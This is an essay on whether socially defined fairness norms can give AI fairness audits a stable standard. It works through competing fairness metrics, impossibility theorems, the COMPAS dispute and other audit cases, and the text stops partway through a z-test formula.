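# Can Socially Defined Fairness Norms Give AI Audits a Stable Standard?

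## What a fairness audit compares, and what "socially defined" can mean

A fairness audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system examines whether the system treats people acceptably, usually by comparing its decisions about different groups. Such systems rank job applicants, score borrowers or estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and their auditors include regulators, consultants and journalists. In the best-known case, from 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. They found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that the program was fair because a high score meant the same thing for both races. The dispute was partly about arithmetic, but the two sides also held the program to different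 standards. People who want such audits usually expect society to supply the standard, but it is far from clear that society has one stable enough for the purpose.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", carried out for accountability. The assessors must be separate from the engineers who built the system, though they may work for the same company. The target must be a particular system or dataset, and somebody must intend the result to have consequences. Birhane and colleagues' survey of the field excludes papers that studied fairness only in the abstract. The expectation, or audit criterion, can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as tight as a numerical threshold. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) add that the standards should be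 "predefined". This matters because an auditor who picks the criterion after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict.

Without a criterion for fairness, an audit can only measure. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, makes this point about software that monitors other software. A monitor can flag any output that departs from what it was told to expect, but people have to specify those expectations. A bank that wants assurance that its loan decisions stay fair cannot learn from the training data what "fair" means. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, accordingly require the parties to an audit to share a definition of fairness beforehand.

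### A hiring example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and a program decides whom to select. Assume for now that everyone knows who is qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified but selected | 10 | 14 |
| Total selected | 50 | 38 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
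| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome in question, which here is being qualified. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) gives the usual formulas for the other two rates. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the program selects, which is 24/30 for group B. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects, which is 14/70 for group B.

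The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For group B it is 0.38/0.50, or 0.76. To turn this measurement into a finding, an auditor might apply the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 and whose legal standing has changed since. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, which is a reason to investigate further but not proof of discrimination. Group B's ratio is below that threshold, but two more hires from the group would raise it to 0.80, which is enough to pass. An auditor who compared true positive rates instead would have found no problem, because qualified applicants in both groups have the same 80% chance of being selected. Metrics often conflict in this way when base rates differ.

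US discrimination law also separates two kinds of wrong an auditor might look for. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a program marks down women because they are women. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC, 2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, gives the example of a résumé filter that favours years of continuous service and so disadvantages people returning from caring responsibilities. If most of those people are women, the filter disadvantages women even though it doesn't use sex as an input. The impact ratio is relevant to disparate impact because it compares outcomes, but it cannot show whether the program used the protected characteristic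 or whether the employer had a good reason for the filter.

Avoiding one of these wrongs can mean committing the other. The same ISO/IEC report lists, among the positive effects of bias, a hiring system that favours one gender to make up for that gender's past under-representation, which, taken literally, is disparate treatment.

### Beliefs, norms and rules

So where should the expectation come from? One of the founding papers of the field appeals to society openly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, began from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, and wrote it as a condition:

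D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible outcomes for x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. d(x, y) is how different the two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the simplest choice of D, if d is 0.1 for two job applicants, their chances of getting the job may differ by at most ten percentage points. The mathematics works with any d, so all the moral judgement is made in choosing d. Dwork and colleagues wrote that d would ideally capture the truth about how similar people are, but that it may otherwise reflect the best available approximation "as agreed upon by society". They wanted d to be public and open to revision, and they expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

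Within a single paragraph, the paper moves between agreement by society, imposition by a regulator and a proposal from campaigners, though these are different things. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) makes a related objection, that the phrase hides how hard it is to state and test the assumptions behind any such measure. The ISO/IEC report is similarly loose. It describes fair treatment as treatment that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms", as if beliefs and norms were much the same, and two pages later leaves fairness undefined because views of it vary across cultures, generations, geographies and political opinions.

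"Socially defined" has at least three senses. It can refer to what people believe is fair, such as the answers a thousand people give when asked whether a hiring tool is fair. It can refer to a social norm, a rule that people in a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to want them to follow it too. Or it can refer to a rule that an authority has publicly adopted, such as a statute or a regulator's threshold.

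The account of social norms comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She holds that a norm exists only if enough people believe that it exists and applies to a given kind of situation, and prefer to follow it if others do too. People brush their teeth whatever they expect of others, but Bicchieri would not ask for pay in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. The salary case involves a fairness norm, which holds only while people have the expectations that support it. Because those expectations can differ between workplaces, a program that set pay by education could respect the norm in one workplace and breach it in another.

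Bicchieri's examples show that the different senses of "socially defined" can conflict. Bribery may be widespread and tolerated in a society where many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribes, so mutual expectations there conflict with both personal belief and law. Her other example is closer to what an auditor might face. Interviewers in Oregon in the early 1970s asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Some may have been flattering themselves, which is a common problem in interviews. Suppose a screening program of the time had given unmarried couples lower scores. An auditor who relied on the landlords' stated attitudes would have failed it. An auditor who relied on what landlords expected of each other would have found no settled norm, and one who relied on housing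 law would have had to read the statute, whatever the landlords thought.

A fourth reading, in which "norm" means what usually happens, is best put aside. Onnes excludes such statistical norms from the expectations that a monitor should enforce. A program that learned from past hiring decisions will match their statistical norm rather well, and people often object to it for that reason.

### A contested concept

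Even if people agreed on one sense of "socially defined", they would still disagree about fairness itself. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested" for concepts such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly with respectable arguments on each side. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished the concept of justice from rival conceptions of it, which helps explain such disputes. People can share the concept, agreeing that institutions should draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary.

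Two such conceptions of fairness can be applied to the hiring table, and the data in it are not enough to choose between them. Under the first, fairness means that people who are qualified today have the same chance whatever their group, and the program passes. Under the second, group B's lower base rate may come from unequal schooling, in which case an employer who takes it as given perpetuates an old unfairness.

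The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, finds that interpretations of fairness vary but converge considerably on non-discrimination and equality as the core of what it requires. That seems right, and it is a reason to resist the view that fairness is merely a matter of taste, but it gives an auditor little to calculate with. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, are more sceptical. They hold that there is no single natural conception of fairness, and that any one meaning looks steady only because people keep working to maintain it, by writing it into definitions, equations and code. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, defines neither bias nor fairness, as Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics*.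 *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) still lists finding a single, universally applicable definition as a major challenge, and says that solving it would make evaluations easier to compare.

Jacobs and Wallach think an auditor can measure fairness before philosophers agree on what it is. Some traditions of measurement require a single agreed understanding of a quality before anyone measures it. Others require only that the measurer state which understanding is in use, and Jacobs and Wallach side with these because researchers often want to measure contested things. In *Fairness*, its guidance for Australian government bodies, the Digital Transformation Agency likewise recommends that officials consult the people affected, define fairness for the particular use of AI and document the definition. This lets others inspect each audit, but two agencies can still document different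 definitions and reach opposite verdicts on the same program.

### Measuring well, and measuring the same

Jacobs and Wallach borrow their framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured qualities that can't be observed directly, such as social status. They call such a quality a construct, and they ask whether the formula that stands in for it is valid and reliable. A valid formula captures the construct, and a reliable one gives similar results for similar inputs, including at different times. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the framework to newer AI systems, links systematic error to lower validity and random error to lower reliability.

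Jacobs and Wallach illustrate poor reliability with the case of a New York teacher. A program that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A program can also produce repeatable results and still be invalid, and their example of poor validity comes from US hospitals. The hospitals used programs to find the patients who most needed extra care, with past spending as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them at the same level of illness. In one such program, they made up only 18% of the patients marked for extra help.

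Fairness metrics have both weaknesses. A program that rejected every applicant would treat all groups identically, but qualified applicants would call it unfair, as ISO/IEC note. In the hiring table, anyone can count selections, but the base rate and the true positive rate depend on knowing who is qualified. "Qualified" is a contested construct that employers estimate from interviews, test scores or later performance, and they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. Two auditors could therefore apply the same metric to the same applicants and still report different true positive rates.

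People who ask for a stable audit standard want something close to reliability, but stability has three senses, and a standard can be stable in one without being stable in the others. A standard is stable across auditors if different auditors reach the same verdict on the same system. Social scientists call the equivalent property inter-rater reliability. Jacobs and Wallach leave it out of their framework as less relevant to quantitative methods, but it is highly relevant when each auditor chooses the method. A standard is stable across places if the verdict still holds in another country, industry or workplace. It is stable over time if the verdict on an unchanged system stays the same from year to year. A detailed national regulation might do well across auditors but badly across places.

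Stability over time is the hardest of these to interpret. Repeated measurements should agree only if the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of adults who measure shorter as they age, even though the ruler is accurate. When a hiring tool passes an audit in one year and fails in another, the auditors may have been careless, or the norm may have changed. To tell which, a reader needs a record of how the auditors got from the norm to the verdict.

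That route has six steps. It starts with a norm, such as that employers should give equally qualified people the same chance. Somebody translates the norm into a metric, such as the true positive rate, and then chooses which groups and applicants to compare, and over what period. The fourth step is to set the tolerance, which is the size of disparity the audit accepts before it reports a failure, and the fifth is to reach a verdict. The last step is revision, when people come to think that the norm has changed or that the metric never expressed it properly, and somebody has to decide whether earlier verdicts still stand. Auditors can disagree at any of these steps. In the hiring example they already disagree at the second, because an auditor who uses the impact ratio flags a program that an auditor who uses the true positive rate clears.

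## Why fairness metrics disagree

The two auditors who disagree about the hiring program may both have counted correctly. They have different ideas of what fairness requires, and each idea has its own formula.

The metrics that compare groups start from four counts. True positives (TP) are people with the outcome in question whom the program selects, and false negatives (FN) are people with the outcome whom it misses. False positives (FP) are people without the outcome whom it selects, and true negatives (TN) are people without the outcome whom it does not select. N is the size of the group.

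| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate, (TP + FP)/N | Each group should get its share of the benefit |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR), TP/(TP + FN) | Qualified people should have the same chance whatever their group |
| Equal false positive rates | False positive rate (FPR), FP/(FP + TN) | People without the outcome should run the same risk of a wrong label |
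| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV), TP/(TP + FP) | A positive prediction should be equally good evidence in each group |
| Calibration | Share with the outcome among people given score s, for every s | A score should mean the same thing in each group |

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) lists eleven such criteria and the motive for each. Of the five in the table, only demographic parity does not depend on who is qualified. That makes it easy to audit, but it is also why many researchers reject it. Hedden notes that even a program that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it whenever base rates differed. The moral weight of error rates depends on the setting, since a false positive helps a job applicant but may mean months in jail for a defendant.

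Calibration applies to scores, and predictive parity is the same thought applied to yes-or-no predictions. If Y = 1 means that a person has the outcome, S is the score and A and B are the groups, calibration requires that, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

A stricter version of calibration also requires the outcome rate in each group to equal the score, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher imagines a score for college applicants under which 70% of the men who get a 7 graduate but only 60% of the women do. An admissions committee that knew this would have a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score.

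Individual fairness, the condition D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) from Dwork and colleagues, has no groups in it.

### What unequal base rates rule out

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and that 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A program selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It selects 50 people from the first group, 10 of them unqualified, and 20 from the second, 4 of them unqualified. The false positive rates are 10/50 and 4/80, or 20% and 5%. The impact ratio is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, half the minimum of 0.8 under the four-fifths rule.

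A more accurate program would not raise that ratio. A perfect predictor selects only the 50 qualified applicants in the first group and the 20 in the second, and its impact ratio is also 0.4. An employer who takes 35 from each group gets a ratio of 1, but at most 20 of the 35 recruits from the second group, or 57%, can be qualified.

| (first group, second group) | Equal TPR and PPV | Perfect predictor | 35 from each group, at best |
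|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50, 20 | 50, 20 | 35, 35 |
| True positive rate | 80%, 80% | 100%, 100% | 70%, 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 80%, 80% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 57% |
| False positive rate | 20%, 5% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 19% |
| Impact ratio | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The last column also violates individual fairness, at least if d depends only on qualification. A qualified person in the second group is certain to get a job, while an equally qualified person in the first group has a 70% chance.

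The unequal false positive rates in the first column are no accident of the numbers. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The program selects TPR × p × N qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified ones. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

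and therefore

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), writing TPR as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. The exception is a program that never selects an unqualified person, even if it misses some qualified ones, because its PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the first group's false positive rate must be four times the second's. To lower it to the second group's 5% and keep predictive parity, the employer would need a program that found only 20% of the qualified people in the first group instead of 80%. The hiring program described earlier, with base rates of 50% and 30%, had equal true and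 false positive rates but not predictive parity, since 80% of those it selected from group A were qualified, against 63% from group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that represent probabilities. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense; people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups; and people who lack the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

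If a is the average score of people with the outcome and b is the average score of people without it, the second and third conditions make a and b the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = pa + (1 − p)b, or p(1 − a + b) = b. If the groups have different base rates, this equation can hold for both only if b = 0 and 1 − a + b = 0, which makes a = 1. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone without it has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

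When base rates are equal, a risk score can meet all three conditions, but it may still fail them. One score that always meets them in this case gives everyone the same number, so it is useless. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that, outside the exceptions, any assignment of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias".

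### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over COMPAS is the standard example because both sides analyzed the same defendants and did the arithmetic correctly. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used scores from Broward County, Florida, obtained through a public records request, and matched them to later arrests. That left 7,214 people whom the county had scored before trial and whose records covered at least two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

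Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS and now called Equivant, replied that the reporters had used the wrong statistics. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for both races, and according to Chouldechova the company's case rested on predictive parity. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, points to the established standards for bias in educational and psychological tests, which concern whether a score predicts equally well for each group. The last three rows of the table are from their reanalysis, and the others follow from ProPublica's counts.

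| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |
| New arrest among those rated medium risk | 56% | 53% |
| New arrest among those rated high risk | 75% | 73% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk by COMPAS. Yet the label was about equally predictive for both races. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labeled higher-risk were rearrested. Chouldechova showed that a score with this property, called predictive parity, had to produce unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both, because the overall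 rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. To match the white false positive rate while keeping predictive parity, COMPAS would have had to label as lower-risk about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%.

The base rates account for much of the gap in false positive rates. If PPV and TPR had been equal for the two races, the identity would have put the Black false positive rate at about 1.6 times the white one. The observed ratio is 1.9 because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants whom police rearrested, against 52% of the white ones, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants only partly offset this. Arithmetic therefore made some imbalance inevitable, but the size of the one ProPublica found also depended on the program and on where the cut-off lay.

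Flores and colleagues objected to that cut-off too, because it grouped medium-risk defendants with high-risk ones. This was a fair criticism of the method, but the disparity remained when ProPublica counted only the high scores, with Black defendants three times as likely as white ones to get a false high-risk rating. Flores and colleagues also objected that the makers had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That objection is harder to dismiss, though it applies as much to the county's use of the scales as to the reporters' analysis.

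Some of the figures are also more sensitive to how the sample is drawn. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year file, which inflated the share of reoffenders. Correcting it lowers that share from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but barely moves the false positive and false negative rates. Each error rate is calculated among people with the same outcome, so the share of reoffenders in the sample has little effect on it, whereas PPV combines people with different outcomes and depends on that share. Two auditors who draw their samples differently are therefore more likely to agree on ProPublica's error rates than on the company's PPV. This is a difference in reliability and doesn't show which metric is the better measure of fairness.

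### What the records leave out

In every row of the COMPAS table, a new arrest counts as a new offence. Chouldechova regarded this as a key limitation of her analysis. According to the FBI, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as law-abiding probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, the error rates that both sides of the dispute use are wrong.

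Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, built a general account of fairness metrics around this problem. They distinguish the qualities on which people would like to base a decision (the construct space) from the measurements they actually have (the observed space) and from the decisions themselves (the decision space). A college may want to admit students with grit, for example, but all it can see is a score on a questionnaire about grit. Their definition of fairness links the first of these spaces to the last:

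if d_P(x, y) ≤ ε, then d_O(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Two people who are within a distance ε of each other in the qualities that matter should get decisions within ε′ of each other. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe those qualities, which make up the "construct space". Anyone who calls a program fair therefore has to make an assumption about that space, and Friedler and colleagues name two. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are essentially accurate. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so a difference between them in the data reflects biased measurement. They prove that a program can guarantee fairness to individuals only under the first assumption, and non-discrimination between groups only under the second.

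*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states two assumptions in probability notation. Let Y′ be the true outcome, Y the recorded outcome and Z the person's group. The first assumption is that Y′ = Y, and the second is that Y′ is independent of Z. If both were true, Y would also be independent of Z, and the recorded base rates would be equal across groups. When those rates differ, at least one of the assumptions is false.

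In the hiring example, if the employer's test of who is qualified is sound, taking 35 people from the second group means hiring at least 15 who can't do the job. But if the test overlooked 30 capable people in that group, both groups have 50 qualified applicants, and taking 35 from each treats them alike. In that case, the predictor that seemed perfect has only copied the test's mistakes. Equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration all measure errors against the recorded outcome, so an auditor who uses them is assuming that the test is sound, whether or not they state this in the audit. An auditor who insists on demographic parity usually assumes something like the second case, in which the test missed qualified people.

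These assumptions are two extremes, and both are wrong if the true number of qualified people in the second group is, say, 35. Audit studies can sometimes narrow the range. Social scientists typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group, which shows discrimination that an employer's own records may hide. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a finding by Sariola and colleagues from the same year. Resampling hiring data to equalise the base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual metrics, but audit-study data still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%. Which assumption an auditor should make is therefore partly an empirical question. But data can't settle what to do when the lower base rate is real and results from unequal schooling, and some people would still use demographic parity in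 that case.

### Whether fairness requires any of these metrics

Hedden draws a different lesson from the impossibility theorems. If several criteria can't all hold, perhaps most of them were never requirements of fairness. To show this, he describes a plainly fair predictor that violates them.

In a thought experiment, people receive coins labelled with their true chance of landing heads, then go at random into one of two rooms. The predictor uses each label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exact proportion to their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are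 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The predictor also predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B. Of the eleven criteria, it satisfies only calibration. Yet nobody has suffered for being in room B. The results differ because room B's coins are closer to even, which makes them harder to predict.

The theorems leave open what happens when base rates are equal. The example shows that even then, the most accurate predictor possible can have unequal error rates if one group's cases are harder to predict. It is less clear how far the argument applies to people. A reply on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site points out that each coin's label is information about that coin alone, whereas most machine learning predicts what one person will do from the records of others. Hedden anticipates part of this objection. He says his argument still works if the predictor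 assesses people's risk of crime or default, as long as they are assigned to rooms at random. He also grants that race is very different from a room, because it has a history of oppression behind it and affects the features that programs use to make predictions. He argues that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness, which is logically correct. But an auditor is rarely looking for a necessary condition. She wants to know whether a gap in error rates between Black and white defendants is a reason for concern, and Hedden allows that it may be evidence of unfairness.

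Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it, because everyone belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated by race but not by sex or age, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor one could define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. For example, in ProPublica's data, COMPAS's high-risk label was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but 61.2% of the men who had it reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who read the label the same way for everyone would have overestimated the risk from women. Hu thinks the same difficulty affects any attempt to infer fairness to individuals from group statistics.

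Fleisher proposes to treat all the metrics as evidence. Passing or failing one can support a conclusion about whether a program is fair when combined with knowledge of the setting, but neither result is decisive alone. This view fits the counterexamples well, and it explains why calibration alone would make a weak audit. Ordinary machine learning often produces calibrated scores without anyone aiming for them, so most programs would pass. The drawback is that evidence needs interpretation, so two auditors with different background knowledge could reasonably reach different verdicts from the same false positive rates.

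The setting also matters because a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it. Chouldechova worked out the effect of a sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum term and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the races equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two terms. If the terms are a year apart, the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points comes to about two and a half months. If a high-risk label brought help instead of a longer sentence, as some risk scores are meant to do, the same gap would favour Black defendants. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the debate over fair algorithms is misdirected because their statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That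 seems too strong for the sentencing rule, where the relationship is exact, but in practice most judges are free to ignore the score.

### How close is close enough

The theorems rule out exact equality, but hardly any auditor demands it. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV may differ slightly between groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. They found 3,640 with no tolerance, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations as long as base rates were less than 20 points apart, and they consider gaps of 10 to 15 points common in practice.

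When accuracy takes the place of PPV, Bell and colleagues have a formula. If γ is the tolerance and Δ the difference in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can satisfy the three constraints is

4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

For the hiring example, with Δ = 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.05, that comes to 56%. This makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because half of those pairs belong to programs that do no better than guessing.

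How much the metrics disagree depends heavily on the program's accuracy. In the hiring example, the false positive rates were 15 points apart when PPV was 80%. If PPV rises to 95% in both groups and the true positive rate stays at 80%, the false positive rates fall to 4.2% and 1.1%. An auditor who accepts a five-point difference can then pass the program on all three metrics. But an auditor who compares the rates by division finds that the first group's false positive rate is still four times the second's. Division is a reasonable choice. The impact ratio uses it to compare selection rates, and *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), a set of impossibility results, measures disparity by the ratio of the groups' risks, although the difference is more commonly used. The impact ratio in the example also stays at 0.4. It measures demographic parity, which was not among the metrics that Bell and colleagues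 set out to reconcile.

Tests on five real datasets gave encouraging but mixed results. The aim was to choose a given share of the people in each dataset so that all three metrics came out roughly equal, without any loss of PPV. For Taiwanese borrowers compared by sex, with default rates of 21% and 24%, this was possible for any share. For Bangladeshi patients at risk of diabetes, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, it was possible only when choosing between 5% and 10% of the patients. In one set of Ukrainian exam results it was never possible, although the base rates were close, at 4% and 11%. Small base rates make such a selection harder, and so does defining groups by race and sex together, because their base rates differ at least as much as those of the broader groups. The task was also easier than a real program's, because the computer chose people whose outcomes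 were already known. The tests therefore showed that a fair selection existed in some cases, but a program that has to predict the outcomes may not find it.

None of this contradicts Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and the smaller the permitted error, the closer one of these must be to holding exactly. The two papers differ mostly over how much error to permit, and a margin of five percentage points leaves considerable room for unequal base rates and imperfect prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also finds that approximate fairness is possible, and it quantifies how much fairness one has to give up to keep the same predictive power as base rates move further apart.

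The same paper proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the disagreement by testing for everything. Extra metrics are still useful because a study that reports only one can hide the most important trade-off, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns. But an auditor who reports several will often find a program well within tolerance on one metric and far outside it on another, and will need a reason beyond the numbers to decide which metric counts.

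## From a metric to a pass or a fail

After auditors agree on a metric, they still have to decide what the program should predict, which people to compare, whether to examine each job separately, at which stage of the process to measure outcomes, how much disparity to accept and how much proof to require. Any of these decisions can turn a pass into a fail.

### The outcome and the people compared

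The hospital program that used cost as a proxy for need shows how an audit's result can depend on the outcome the auditor chooses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those marked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Yet the program predicted costs equally well for both races, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. An auditor testing calibration would probably have passed the program with cost as the outcome, but would have failed it with illness as the outcome.

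Comparing selection rates would have misled an auditor here. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so Black patients made up 12% of the sample. They were already over-represented among those marked for help, at 17.7%. The impact ratio for white patients is therefore about 0.65, and an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have concluded that white patients were at a disadvantage.

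Illness is a better outcome than cost for this purpose, but there are several ways to measure it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total costs with avoidable costs and with the number of active chronic conditions. Even the number of chronic conditions has a version of the original problem, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses.

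Auditors also have to decide which people are alike enough to compare. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, used car insurance quotes that ProPublica had gathered from 34 Illinois insurers, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with no accidents. The average premium was $482 in zip codes where most residents were not white and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35%. Insurers' losses per vehicle were only 12% higher in the first group. When Huang and Hooker compared areas with similar losses, and allowed for whether an area was in Chicago, the gap ranged from 9% to 43% depending on the insurer. The industry objected that the state's loss figures were a poor substitute for each company's own estimates of risk. Finer controls might well shrink the gap, but if an insurer had drawn its pricing territories along racial lines, controlling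 for territory would hide the racial disparity the auditor was looking for.

Statistics can't settle which variables an audit can legitimately control for. For example, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that location is a legitimate reason to charge someone more for flood insurance, but not to lower their credit score because they live in a poor neighbourhood.

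### One job or many

One supplier's software may screen applicants for hundreds of employers, so an auditor can judge the supplier as a whole, each employer or each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the records of pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants by how they played online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics's own database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

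Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the rate for Black applicants by the rate for white applicants gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues, who aggregate across positions differently, report 0.84. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

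Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates was also too large to put down to chance. To check for chance they used a z-test. Let s₁ be the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ that of the group of interest, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. Then

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

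z = (s₁ − s₂)/√[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

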